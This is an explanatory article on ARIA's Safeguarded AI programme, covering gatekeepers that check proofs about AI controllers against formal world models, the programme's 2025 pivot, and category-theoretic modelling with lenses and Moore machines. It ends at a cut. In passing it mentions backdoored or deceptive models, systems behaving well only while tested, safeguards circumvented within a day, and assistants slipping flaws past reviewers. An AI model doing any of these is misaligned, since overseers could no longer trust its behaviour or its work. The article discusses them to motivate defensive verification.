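# Gatekeepers for untrusted AI: checking proposed policies against category-theoretic world models in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

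## The gatekeeper proposal and the programme that funded it

In AI safety, a gatekeeper is an arrangement that lets an AI system act in the world only after a small trusted program has checked a mathematical proof that the system's behaviour is safe enough. The proof refers to a formal model of the world, and "safe enough" is defined exactly, usually as keeping the probability of some defined harm below a stated number. Nobody has to trust the AI system or understand how it works inside. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a publicly funded British research agency, has paid for work on this idea since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's budget is £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

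David Dalrymple, a software engineer who usually goes by "davidad", founded the programme. A programme director at ARIA publishes a thesis stating the programme's central hypothesis, then funds outside teams to test it. Dalrymple published the first thesis, which contains the full version of the gatekeeper proposal, in February 2024. Nora Ammann succeeded him and published a substantially different thesis in May 2026.

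### Why tests fall short of a guarantee

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) begins with two common ways of checking a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) before release. In an evaluation, testers pick a finite set of prompts, sample the model's answers, and estimate how often an answer is unsafe. Developers release the model if the rate is at most p per cent. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst output they can, and developers release the model if those people find nothing unsafe.

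Both methods can show that a problem exists, but they show much less when they find nothing. If one prompt in a million triggers a dangerous answer, a test with ten thousand random prompts will miss it about 99% of the time. The first hundred million prompts from the public will then trigger it about a hundred times. These figures assume that users type at random, but someone who wants the dangerous answer will look for it. Dalrymple adds that users also run models inside larger programs that call them repeatedly ("scaffolding"), and that there are vastly more such programs than prompts.

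*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives some less hypothetical reasons to worry about relying on tests and track records. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety measures within a day. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without the trigger. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave well until the test ends. Even if a system isn't gaming its tests, its track record is weaker evidence of safety when conditions change. For example, a million accident-free miles by a self-driving car mean less once human drivers start to drive more aggressively around such cars.

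They accept that empirical work can yield real bounds. If two sensors each fail at most once in n uses, and the failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. But this bound depends on assuming independence. More generally, bounds from testing depend on assuming that the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, which the tests can't establish.

Dalrymple asks for a statement of a different form:

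$$\forall C \in I:\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\text{the AI system's trajectory in } C \text{ is unsafe}\big] \le p\%$$

Here C is an initial condition of the environment, a trajectory is the course of events that follows once the system starts acting there, and I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. The expectation averages over chance, so for each C it is the probability that things go wrong from that starting point. The inequality limits this probability for every C in the family, including the worst one and those no one thought of, whereas a test only estimates an average over the cases the testers happened to draw. Testing cases one at a time can't cover an infinite family, but a proof can, just as geometers can prove something about all triangles without measuring each one.

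The inequality's bound p is not zero, and it does not apply to conditions outside the family I. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on who defines I and how broadly, as critics of the approach have stressed. Dalrymple complained in 2024 that hardly anyone was working on such guarantees, because most people in the field considered them either impossible or too slow and costly to be worthwhile.

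### The parts of a guarantee

Proving anything about unsafe trajectories requires mathematical definitions of "trajectory" and "unsafe". A world model defines "trajectory" by formally describing the environment's possible states and how they change, including in response to the AI system's actions. A specification defines "unsafe" by formally stating what must hold in the world model. Without a world model, one can only write requirements about the AI system's own inputs and outputs, for instance that a tiny change to an image shouldn't change the label a classifier gives it. Such requirements are useful, but they don't establish physical safety, because whether a command to open a valve hurts somebody depends on what is on the other side of the valve.

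The proof is about the controller, the policy (often a neural network) that maps observations to actions. A certificate is evidence that this controller meets the specification when placed in the world model. Good certificates are hard to find and easy to check. For example, showing that 2,021 is not prime takes some searching for factors. Once 43 and 47 are found, anyone can multiply them to check, even if the person who found them is dishonest. The checker is the small program that does the equivalent of this multiplication, and the verifier is the checker and the proof search together. The search can be arbitrarily complex and doesn't need to be trusted, because a bad search may fail to find a certificate but can't get a false one past a correct checker.

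Dalrymple and colleagues build their definition of "guaranteed safe AI" from these parts. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that a world model, a safety specification and a verifier produce between them, on three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
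3. The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximates those effects.

An over-approximate model allows every behaviour the real environment can produce, and possibly more. A bound that holds for everything the model allows therefore also holds for the real environment. A model that allows too much may reduce the controller's performance or make a proof impossible to find, but it doesn't make a valid proof misleading. This third condition looks like the most demanding of the three, because it concerns how the formal model relates to the physical world, and a checker can examine only the formal model.

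The definition is also looser than the word "proof" suggests. It allows certificates and sound probability bounds, but also estimates that converge on the right bound only as computing time grows. A later revision of the first thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), widened the programme's machine-learning plans to include such estimates, provided the method includes adversarial training. This is a real concession, because an estimate can still be wrong when somebody relies on it.

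Most of this is familiar to engineers who verify software or aircraft controls. The programme's distinctive bet was on the language for writing world models. A model of an electricity grid must combine continuous physics, discrete switches and random demand, and it may need to connect to models from other fields. Dalrymple's example is a lockdown, which belongs in an epidemic model but changes electricity demand. The programme's theory track, which designs the languages for models, specifications and certificates, therefore drew heavily on category theory.

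A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a way to compose the arrows, so that an arrow from A to B and another from B to C give an arrow from A to C. Composition must be associative (with three arrows in a row, it makes no difference which pair you compose first), and every object needs an arrow to itself that changes nothing when composed with another. The objects might be sets, with functions as the arrows, or kinds of signal, with the arrows being machines that turn one kind into another. Category theory ignores what the objects are made of and studies how the arrows compose, so it is a natural place to ask when facts about the parts determine facts about the whole. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis of May 2026, Nora Ammann argues that circuits, hybrid automata (models that mix continuous change with discrete jumps) and Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places)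 are all diagrams in the categorical sense, and that one common foundation can therefore support them all. The double operadic theory of systems, or DOTS, is the programme's main attempt to build that foundation.

### From a frontier model to a certified controller

Dalrymple lays the gatekeeper out as a workflow. It starts from one pretrained frontier model and ends with a different system in operation.

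1. Developers make several copies of the frontier model and fine-tune them as assistants, keeping their scale to roughly human level.
2. One assistant discusses risks and benefits with the people who have to agree on the specification, and proposes changes to it. Others propose changes to the world model: one works from dialogue with groups of trusted experts, one from scientific papers, one from data.
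3. The proposals go into a version-control system, the kind of tool that programmers use to track edits to code. People audit and review every change. The result is a full safety specification, which includes the family I.
4. Another copy of the frontier model, potentially a strongly superhuman one, goes through a variant of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that aims for a network with high verifiability. Developers may also prune the network or distil it into a smaller one. What comes out is the controller.
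5. A proof search, which also runs on AI, looks for a certificate that the controller satisfies the inequality for every C in I. If the search turns up conditions in which the controller fails, those counterexamples can go back into training.
6. The checker, which has its own formal proof of correctness, reads the certificate. If it accepts, the operators deploy the controller.

One application in the first thesis is balancing an electricity grid. The assistants would help engineers write a model of the lines, the generators and the ways demand can vary. The engineers and other stakeholders would decide which failures are unacceptable and how rare they must be. Training a network to run the grid would begin only after that. The network could be far better at the job than its reviewers, because they would need to understand only the model and the specification, not the network's reasoning.

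The assistants stay near human level, while the controller may go far beyond it. Dalrymple wants the world model to serve as the "root of trust" for the whole certification, so teams of people must be able to audit it. The thesis gives no reason for the cap on the assistants, but presumably it is there because a much smarter assistant could slip something into the model that no reviewer would notice. The checker wouldn't catch it either, since it takes the model as given.

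The certificate covers only the controller, which is one network with one set of weights, in one modelled environment, under one specification. If the weights change, the certificate no longer applies. The frontier model that the controller came from is not certified. It could be deceptive or carry a hidden backdoor, and a correct proof about the controller would still hold. A certificate for the grid controller would therefore not justify releasing the parent model as a chatbot. The aim was to offer an alternative to that kind of release. In its later account of the programme, ARIA contrasts this way of deploying AI with the "general-purpose chat API", through which companies sell open-ended access to their models.

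The parent model's flaws can still affect the final guarantee through the assistants that draft the world model and the specification, because these assistants are also copies of the parent model. The guarantee relies on human review rather than proof to catch their mistakes, so a reviewer who approves a bad patch weakens every certificate that depends on it.

The workflow uses a lot of AI, but the final check on whether a proof is valid is made by an ordinary program that contains no information about grids. ARIA (2024) made the arrangement sound simpler at the launch, when it described the gatekeeper as a targeted AI that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

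### What the programme set out to show

Dalrymple split the work into three technical areas and aimed each at an objection he expected to hear. Scaffolding addressed the objection that nobody can formally specify real-world safety. Its teams would build the modelling language, the software to store models and check certificates, and the interfaces for domain experts. Machine Learning addressed the objection that, even if safety could be specified, training a system to satisfy the specification would never be worthwhile. Its aim was to demonstrate, in simulation, a learned controller with verified safety bounds and better performance than uncertified controllers. Applications addressed the objection that industry would ignore the result, and the answer was to be a real deployment run by a real organisation.

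Dalrymple's larger political hope for the programme was a global scientific consensus that the world could do well by using frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He defined doing well as taking under fifteen years to reach the point where it would be safe to unleash superhuman AI agents fully, while gaining more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime. In a simple game-theoretic model, he placed current opinion at about 30 years and 3 per cent, where rival developers see no reason to cooperate. A successful programme would shift opinion to about 13 years and 6 per cent, where joining becomes a rational choice. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements, but the technical demonstrations were meant to help bring about that shift. A certified grid controller would be useful in itself and as evidence to show governments and AI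 companies.

The programme went roughly to plan for about a year and a half. Yoshua Bengio joined as Scientific Director in August 2024 (ARIA, 2024). In February 2025 the agency opened a call for the software and interface work, which Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) lists at £14.2m for three to six teams. The largest single award was to be in machine learning. The archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page offered £18m, about 30 per cent of the whole budget, to one non-profit organisation with strong governance and security. Up to five teams got funding to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

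### The change of course

ARIA never made the £18m award. Dalrymple explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview that the agency published on 28 November 2025. Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, were consistent with this. He now expected ordinary commercial models to anyway gain many of the skills that the machine-learning team was supposed to develop. Shortly before the application deadline, he told colleagues that he would more likely than not pick no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, and they did.

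This argument is sensible for writing world models and searching for proofs, since there is little reason to pay a new institute to fine-tune models if off-the-shelf ones can do both. It applies less well to training certifiable controllers, which was also part of the cancelled area. That needs more than a model that is good at mathematics, because somebody has to set up the training loop and produce a controller whose behaviour a proof can bound.

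The money went to the tooling side, which Dalrymple now wanted to serve software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems. His leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second call for physical applications and redirected that area towards cybersecurity. ARIA's stated reason is that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that companies would not make high-risk dual-use AI openly available, but companies had since done so.

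Dalrymple handed the directorship to Ammann in spring 2026, after almost three years, and stayed on as Technical Advisor. The handover had taken place by 30 April, when ARIA published *Term-limited by design* (2026). Ammann had worked on the programme from the start. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed her as Programme Director in mid-October 2026. In late November the team list omitted her, although the text on the same page still announced her appointment.

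Ammann's thesis of May 2026 gives two reasons for the new direction. One is the pace of AI progress, which led ARIA to move the £18m into tooling. The other is that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. Its starting problem has accordingly shifted from Dalrymple's concern, the danger of releasing a frontier model that nobody could vouch for, to AI agents that write software far faster than anyone can verify it. Ammann wants AI to produce the missing proofs as well. Two technical areas remain, Tooling and Applications, and the programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

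In the introduction to the November interview, ARIA says that "our conviction in the vision for the Safeguarded AI programme remains unchanged". That is fair for the technical core. The 2026 thesis still includes world models that can express several kinds of uncertainty, specifications that bound the probability of harm, and certificates that untrusted AI finds and a small checker approves. It also still leaves room for certified controllers of physical systems later on. But the programme no longer includes the plan to persuade the world that powerful AI should operate *only* behind such a gate, which was a large part of Dalrymple's reason for building one in 2024.

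Dalrymple was more pessimistic in public than the agency's wording suggests. In January 2026 he told the Guardian, in remarks reported by Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, that the science needed to make advanced AI systems reliable is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He thought the next best thing was to control and mitigate the downsides. That fits the turn to cybersecurity, because a verified firewall works whether or not the AI on the other side of it has a certificate.

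ARIA has since directed its funding to the new thesis. A first cybersecurity call ran from 18 May to 1 July 2026. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026) lists £2.5m to £3.5m for each team that builds verified components and £2m to £3m for a red team to attack them. By late November ARIA was backing eight projects with a total of £22m. In early December it was taking further applications on a rolling basis from teams that would work in eight-week sprints and have the central red team attack each verified system.

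## Building the world model from parts

Anyone who writes a world model must first choose a language, and the usual choice is a formalism that already suits the problem. In Modelica, engineers describe physical components by their equations and then connect them. Stochastic Petri nets suit supply chains and epidemics, where things move from place to place at random times. Hybrid automata suit systems that change smoothly and then switch, such as a thermostat. Someone who can write a simulator with random draws may prefer a probabilistic programming language, which lets other software reason about the simulator as well as run it. These formalisms have textbooks, tools and experienced users.

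ARIA's programme instead set out to build a common, more general language in which modellers could express all of these formalisms and connect models from different ones. That is a much larger job, and it isn't obvious that proving one controller safe requires such a language.

### The argument for a common substrate

Part of the argument is that existing tools lack features the programme needs. Dalrymple (2024), in *Programme Discussion Report*, called Modelica and similar languages inadequate for expressing probabilistic models of real systems or keeping them under version control, let alone for holding proofs about neural controllers. On its own, this argument leaves open the option of trying to add the missing features to those languages.

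Dalrymple's deeper reason is breadth. His first thesis borrows from *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay in which the AI researcher Richard Sutton argues that the world's complexity is endless, so researchers should build in only general methods for finding and capturing it. Dalrymple concludes that the programme should design a "meta-ontology", a framework in which other people write ontologies, rather than an ontology of its own. An ontology is a list of the kinds of things there are and how they can relate. One of his examples of a meta-ontology is the theory of differential equations, which contains no list of physical quantities but can describe almost any quantity that changes smoothly. Ammann kept this reasoning in 2026, arguing that hard-coding any one language would limit the possible applications too early.

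This is a slightly odd use of Sutton, whose essay favours learning and search over hand-designed structure. A categorical framework is still designed by hand, though at a higher level. But people have to audit the world model, so some part of the system has to use a language they can read.

In the April 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple listed the kinds of model that the eventual language should cover, "many, if not all" of them:

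| Family | What the models describe | Members on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Petri nets | Tokens moving between places | Petri nets in general |
| Differential equations | Continuous change | Ordinary, partial, stochastic, random and jump-diffusion equations |
| Markov processes and games | Random steps that depend only on the present state, sometimes with decision-makers | Markov chains, Markov decision processes, Markov automata, stochastic games, mean-field games, open games |
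| Hybrid systems | Continuous change with jumps | Generalised stochastic hybrid systems |
| Probabilistic models | Dependence between uncertain quantities | Bayesian networks, causal models, factor graphs, probabilistic programs (large language models among them), score-based generative models |

The models also have to combine, even when they are of different kinds. One model's behaviour might set another's parameters. Two systems might run side by side and have to agree at a shared boundary. Or a system might switch between modes, such as normal running and emergency shutdown. Dalrymple also wanted modellers to be able to state and verify that one model exactly simulates another, is a sound simplification of it, or never differs from it by more than a given distance.

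The call prioritises short descriptions over fast computation. This makes sense for auditing, since people can review a model that fits on a few pages. It's less helpful for verification, because it can still be practically impossible to prove anything about a very short model.

Dalrymple also wanted to lift most restrictions on a model's state space, the set of all conditions that its system can be in. Many verification tools need this set to be finite. He wanted to drop that assumption, and also the assumptions that the states are discrete or that finitely many numbers can describe each one. Engineers do work with systems that break the last assumption. For example, the temperature along a pipe is a curve, which no finite list of numbers captures exactly. The only restriction he wanted to keep is that the space be σ-compact, meaning that it is a union of countably many compact pieces. In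 ordinary n-dimensional space, a piece is compact if it is bounded and includes its own edge, so the number line qualifies as the union of the intervals from −1 to 1, from −2 to 2, and so on. Some infinite-dimensional spaces qualify too, such as the space of infinite sequences of readings that each lie between 0 and 1.

The programme's documents repeatedly compare its aim to the relational model of data, which the computer scientist Edgar Codd published in 1970. Codd represented data as tables and defined a small algebra for combining them, so a query could state what the user wanted without specifying how the computer stored it. SQL and the database industry were built on this model. Dalrymple hoped for something similar for uncertain knowledge, with uses in climate modelling, insurance and macroeconomics. Ammann added that the heaviest users would now be AI agents. The comparison conveys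 the ambition well but understates the mathematical difficulty. Codd needed only one kind of object, the table, with one meaning, whereas the programme has to combine objects as different as differential equations and Petri nets, which don't even share a notion of time.

### The case for one mature formalism

One of the programme's own teams has committed to a single formalism, stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets. The team is led by the computer scientist Jade Master and has £279,000 from ARIA. In these nets the tokens carry data (their "colour"), the data can change continuously while a token sits in a place, and tokens can move at random times. Manifund's *Developing correct-by-construction world models for verification of frontier AI*, a funding page for the team, lists self-driving cars, power grids, supply chains and epidemics as applications. These are close to the range of problems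 that is supposed to require a substrate. The team has also developed an initial method for checking the nets against requirements, which uses Monte Carlo optimisation and is already in use in Petrinaut, a Petri net editor.

A single formalism also leaves designers with only one meaning to define and one checker to write, and reviewers with only one language to learn. An electricity company that wants a certified grid controller doesn't particularly need to express mean-field games.

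The weak point is size, since ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Master's team lists this "state space explosion" among the problems it still has to manage, and plans to do so by using category theory to prove theorems about composition. So even the team with one formalism needs a theory of how parts make up a whole. These nets also lacked some of what Dalrymple wanted, since the topics participants raised at the March 2024 workshop included extending them to infinite-dimensional state spaces.

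Generality has also made the work harder. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, the mathematician John Baez recounts that many teams of category theorists were designing formalisms, and that David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK was supposed to integrate them all, which Baez thought "would be a huge job". Dalrymple then cut all but a few teams off from the main project, keeping DOTS and a software infrastructure for programming with categories. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025), an online discussion among category theorists, one participant defended the plan on the grounds that most of the ingredients already existed and the innovation was mostly in doing everything at once. That is a fair defence, but doing everything at once is also the risky part of the plan.

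For a single proof about a single plant, a mature formalism looks like the better choice. A substrate becomes worthwhile when people need to combine models from different fields, as in Dalrymple's lockdown example, or want to replace the model of one component without rewriting the others. DOTS includes several of the older formalisms as special cases, so choosing a substrate doesn't mean abandoning them.

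### Systems, interfaces and interactions

In *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, Libkind and Myers (2025) argue that different problems call for different definitions of a system. They therefore describe what any such definition must come with, instead of choosing one.

Every system has an interface, which is its only point of contact with the outside. An interaction connects systems that have specified inner interfaces into a single system with a specified outer interface. That system can in turn be part of a larger one. Maps between systems record that one system simplifies, contains or simulates another.

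Libkind and Myers illustrate this with an epidemic. One small Petri net models infection with a single transition that takes a susceptible person and an infected person and returns two infected people. Another net models recovery by turning an infected person into a recovered one. The infection net exposes its "susceptible" and "infected" places at its interface, and the recovery net exposes "infected" and "recovered". The interaction is an instruction to treat the two "infected" places as one. Applying it gives the standard SIR (susceptible, infected, recovered) model of epidemiology.

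The instruction isn't specific to infection or recovery and would join any two nets that expose two places each. Modellers can therefore store a connection pattern separately from the systems it connects, reuse it and nest it inside other patterns. An operad is a collection of operations that each turn several inputs into one output, where the output of one operation can be an input to another. The "operadic" in DOTS's name refers to this structure, with ways of connecting systems as the operations.

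### Moore machines and lenses

The two Petri nets share a place, and neither of them sends signals to the other. A controller does send signals, so for control problems the natural kind of system is a Moore machine, a standard object in computer science. It has a set S of states, a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs, together with two functions, which Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, call the update u and the view v:

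$$u: S \times I \to S \qquad\qquad v: S \to O$$

The update maps the current state and an input from I to the next state. The view, v, maps the state to the machine's output in O. The interface is the pair of I and O, and the rest of the world is affected by the state only through v.

A Moore machine's output depends only on its state, not directly on its current input. The output is therefore already fixed when the input arrives, so a modeller can safely wire it back to the input. If the output could depend on the input at the same instant, this feedback might create a circular definition with no solution or several.

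A small example is a counter with states 0 and 1. It outputs its state, flips when it receives a 1, and keeps its state when it receives a 0. Two of these counters, "ones" and "twos", can be wired together so that the outside input goes to "ones" and the output of "ones" goes to "twos". If the outside input is always 1, "ones" flips at every step, and "twos" flips only when "ones" is showing a 1. With the state of "twos" written first, the pair goes through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00, so together they form a counter with four states.

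To describe the wiring without describing the counters, Libkind and Myers use a lens. A lens from an inner interface with inputs I₁ and outputs O₁ to an outer interface with inputs I₂ and outputs O₂ is a pair of functions:

$$w: O_1 \to O_2 \qquad\qquad w^\sharp: O_1 \times I_2 \to I_1$$

The function w computes the whole system's output from the outputs of its parts. The function w♯ (pronounced "w sharp") computes the parts' inputs from their outputs and the input from outside the system. For the counters, w♯ takes the two displayed digits and the outside input. It passes the outside input to "ones" and the digit displayed by "ones" to "twos".

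A Moore machine is itself a lens. If both slots of the inner interface hold the set of states S, the pair of functions that the definition asks for is exactly v and u. Connecting machines is therefore the same operation as composing lenses. The modeller first places the machines side by side, pairing up their states, inputs and outputs, and then composes the result with the lens for the wiring:

$$v_{\text{new}}(s) = w(v(s)) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{new}}(s, j) = u\big(s,\; w^\sharp(v(s), j)\big)$$

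In the update formula, j is the outside input. The parts output v(s), the wiring determines each part's input from v(s) and j, and each part then updates by its original rule.

Composition of lenses is associative, as it must be in any category. Engineers can therefore connect a pump to a pipe, treat the pair as one box, and install that box in a plant. The resulting model is the same as if they had wired everything together at once.

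### A cooling loop

Suppose that coolant circulates past some equipment, for example a rack of servers, and that an AI controller can warm or cool the coolant. Let x be the number of degrees by which the coolant is above its target temperature and y the same for the equipment. With a prime for the value at the next step, the two parts are:

$$x' = 0.5x + i \qquad\qquad y' = 0.5y + 0.2m$$

Left alone, each deviation halves at every step. The input i is whatever pushes the coolant's temperature up or down, and m is the coolant deviation that the equipment feels. As Moore machines, with real numbers for all states, inputs and outputs, they are:

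$$\begin{aligned}
\text{coolant:}\quad & u_1(x,i) = 0.5x + i, & v_1(x) &= x \\
\text{equipment:}\quad & u_2(y,m) = 0.5y + 0.2m, & v_2(y) &= y
\end{aligned}$$

The coolant affects the equipment through m = x. The equipment warms the coolant in return, and the controller adds its action a, so i = a + ky with k = 1. The lens for this connection is:

$$w(x,y) = (x,y) \qquad\qquad w^\sharp\big((x,y),a\big) = (a + ky,\; x)$$

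Composing the lens with the two machines side by side gives a single machine with two state variables and one input:

$$x' = 0.5x + y + a \qquad\qquad y' = 0.2x + 0.5y$$

Suppose the coolant starts one degree too warm, the equipment starts on target, and the controller does nothing. By itself, the coolant's deviation would go 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. In the loop, it goes 1, 0.5, 0.45, 0.425, because the equipment has warmed by 0.2 degrees and keeps returning heat. The deviations still shrink, but in the long run by only about 5% a step.

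The AI controller attaches in the same way. If it is a function π that maps both observed deviations to a = π(x, y), it is one more lens, whose outer interface has no inputs left to set. The composition formula is the same even if π is a neural network with millions of weights.

The term ky makes this lens more than a plain wiring diagram, which can copy, drop or reroute a signal but can't do arithmetic on it. General lenses can compute anything on the way, so Libkind and Myers show how to restrict a theory to simpler connections, or to wires with a chosen set of "function boxes" on them. A modeller could also avoid arithmetic in the connection by giving the coolant separate inputs for a and y and moving the sum into its update function. The composite would be identical, but k would then be in the coolant's model. In the version above, k is in the connection, where somebody who reviews the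 components one at a time could easily miss it.

### Why there are two kinds of arrow

A modeller often wants to replace a detailed model with a simpler one and still know how the two relate. In DOTS a map between systems expresses the relation. For Moore machines, a map from a detailed machine to a simpler one (with bars over its symbols) translates states by a function σ, outputs by f and inputs by f♯, where these satisfy:

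$$\bar v(\sigma(s)) = f(v(s)) \qquad\qquad \bar u\big(\sigma(s),\, f^\sharp(v(s), i)\big) = \sigma(u(s,i))$$

The second equation requires that simplifying and then taking a step lead to the same place as taking a step and then simplifying.

The cooling loop has such a map to a machine with only one state variable. Set z = x + √5·y. A little algebra on the joint equations gives

$$z' = \left(0.5 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 5}\right) z + a \;\approx\; 0.947z + a$$

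so z evolves on its own, and anybody who cares only about z can forget x and y. The price is that z can be zero while the coolant is 22 degrees too warm and the equipment 10 degrees too cold. A bound on z in the simple model is a true bound on z in the detailed one, but it doesn't limit x or y separately.

Libkind and Myers give a map from the SIR model to a coarser model that merges "recovered" with "susceptible". People in the coarser model can catch the disease again after recovering, which never happens in the SIR model. Every course of events in the SIR model has a counterpart in the coarser one, so the coarser model is an over-approximation of the kind that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for.

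A map can also pick out one possible run of a machine. Such a map goes into the machine from a clock, which is a Moore machine whose state is a whole number that goes up by one at each step. Steady states, periodic orbits and some of the functions that engineers use to prove stability are also maps in this sense.

Maps and lenses must be different kinds of arrow because they handle inputs differently. A lens takes outputs from the inner interface to the outer one and inputs from the outer to the inner, while a map takes both from the detailed interface to the simple one. So the framework needs a structure with two kinds of arrow, called a double category. Its "loose" arrows are for connecting systems, and its "tight" arrows are for comparing them. In *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, Corfield (2025) describes the loose direction as being about composition and the tight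 direction as being about behaviour.

Squares relate the two kinds of arrow. Corfield's introductory example has sets as its objects, functions as one kind of arrow and relations as the other. Suppose one relation links people to the offices where they work, and another links countries that are the same or share a border. One function sends each person to their home country, and another sends each office to the country it is in. These four arrows form a square, which is valid if everybody works in their home country or a country that borders it.

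In DOTS, a valid square means that a comparison is compatible with a connection. If every part has a map to a simpler part, and the maps on the interfaces fit the wiring, then the whole system has a map to the system built from the simpler parts. A team can therefore simplify its own component without seeing the others. The map to z doesn't come from maps on the separate parts, because z mixes the states of both, and finding it required the joint equations. The theory guarantees that compatible simplifications combine, but not that a system's useful simplifications will come from simplifying its parts.

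Earlier frameworks had only some of these features. Libkind and Myers report that some had no maps between systems, or only maps between systems with identical interfaces, while another had more flexible maps but required every interface to divide into inputs and outputs. DOTS grew out of Myers's 2021 paper *Double categories of open dynamical systems*. According to *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (2026), the 2025 version resolved a technical problem of strictness in the 2021 approach.

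### Doctrines

Petri nets and Moore machines connect in different ways, so one set of definitions can't serve both. Libkind and Myers call a full set of answers (what the systems are, what their interfaces are, how they connect, what the maps are) a systems theory. A doctrine is a recipe that turns a small amount of mathematical data into a whole systems theory. Their paper covers three main families:

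- In the port-plugging doctrine, systems join when modellers glue parts of them together. It covers Petri nets, as well as the stock-and-flow and causal loop diagrams that people use in fields such as epidemiology.
- In the variable-sharing doctrine, systems join by agreeing on the value of a shared variable, and neither has to be the cause. This suits physics, where the law for a resistor relates voltage and current without making either of them the input. It covers the control theorist Jan Willems's "behavioural" approach and parts of classical mechanics.
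- In the doctrine of generalised Moore machines, systems join through lenses. It covers deterministic and nondeterministic machines, partially observable Markov decision processes (random systems in which an agent acts without seeing the full state) and ordinary differential equations.

The last of these covers many kinds of system because its update can return any "change", not only the next state, and each theory specifies what counts as a change. If a change is a new state, the result is an ordinary Moore machine. If it is a set of possible new states, the machine is nondeterministic. A probability distribution over new states gives a Markov decision process, and a velocity gives a differential equation. Combining probability with Knightian uncertainty, which has no probabilities attached, takes more care.

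To add random noise to the cooling loop, a modeller would replace 0.5x + i with a distribution centred on 0.5x + i, do the same for y, and leave the lens alone. This assumes the two sources of noise are independent, because Capucci and Myers treat the distributions of random machines placed side by side as independent when combining them. If a heatwave disturbs both the coolant and the equipment, the modeller has to add the heatwave as a component that feeds both. Otherwise the model will underestimate how often both are disturbed at once.

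The three doctrines cover much of Dalrymple's list, but Libkind and Myers mention neither hybrid systems nor stochastic differential equations in their summary of what they construct. Those are large omissions for a programme about physical infrastructure, where equipment trips, valves shut and demand is random. The constructions are general enough that other researchers may be able to include them.

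Even with a theory for each kind of model, somebody has to translate at least one model before two of different kinds can be joined. DOTS helps because a suitable translation between the data behind two theories automatically gives a translation between the theories that respects composition. For example, Euler's method replaces a differential equation with small discrete steps, and discretising the parts before joining them gives the same model as joining them first and then discretising. That model can still be a bad approximation if the steps are too long.

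Mathematicians have started to bring logic into the same framework, hoping to write models and the statements about them in compatible languages. *Double-functorial representation of regular hyperdoctrines* (2025) treats certain logical theories as theories of systems, so that formulas connect along wiring diagrams much as Petri nets do. This work is still at an early stage. In an August 2026 seminar talk, *Hyperdoctrines in DOTS*, Nachmany still listed worked examples of specific certificates for specific Moore machines as a next step.

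### What the modeller still has to supply

DOTS ensures that a composite is well formed. A wire that carries one type of signal can't connect to an input of another type, and every correct connection of systems is itself a system with a definite meaning. The more finely the modeller distinguishes types, the more errors this catches. In the cooling loop every wire carries a real number, so the mistake would go undetected if the modeller swapped x and y. Separate types for coolant temperature and equipment temperature would expose it. DOTS also defines exactly when one model simplifies another, and the equations in that definition do depend on the coefficients. With any k other than 1, the map from the cooling loop to z would not satisfy them.

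But this test compares two models with each other. DOTS doesn't determine whether deviations halve at each step, whether 0.2 is the right strength for the coolant's effect on the equipment, or whether heat flows back to the coolant at all. If the true value of k were 2, the lens would be just as well typed. The coolant and the equipment, taken separately, would behave as before, with each deviation halving when nothing disturbs it, but in the loop, with the controller idle, the deviations would eventually grow by about 13% a step instead of fading. An engineer has to get k from measurements of the actual plant.

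## Stating what is uncertain and what counts as safe

In the cooling loop, the constant k is how many degrees the coolant warms for each degree that the equipment is above target. With the controller idle, the deviations die away only if k is below 1.25. An engineer who measures k won't get a single number. Suppose the instruments show only that k lies between 0.8 and 1.4. How likely is it that the idle loop is unstable?

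An engineer who spreads the probability evenly over that interval gets 25%. A colleague might instead describe the same coupling as the number of degrees by which the equipment must exceed its target to warm the coolant by one degree. That number lies between about 0.71 and 1.25, and an even spread over it gives 16%. Both engineers have the same measurements, and neither has evidence for an even spread. Cases like this are Dalrymple's main reason for wanting possibilities without probabilities in the world model. Some sets of possibilities don't come with a probability distribution, or even a natural definition of an even spread.

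Uncertainty of this kind is called Knightian. A modeller could treat all uncertainty this way, listing everything that can happen and requiring the controller to be safe in every case. That might work for k, but not for a grid in which any generator can fail on any day. All of them could fail at once, and no controller could keep the lights on then, so none would pass. The model can avoid this problem by using decades of failure records, which show that such a coincidence is extremely rare. So a useful world model needs probabilities where there is evidence for them and Knightian uncertainty for the rest.

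### Sets of distributions

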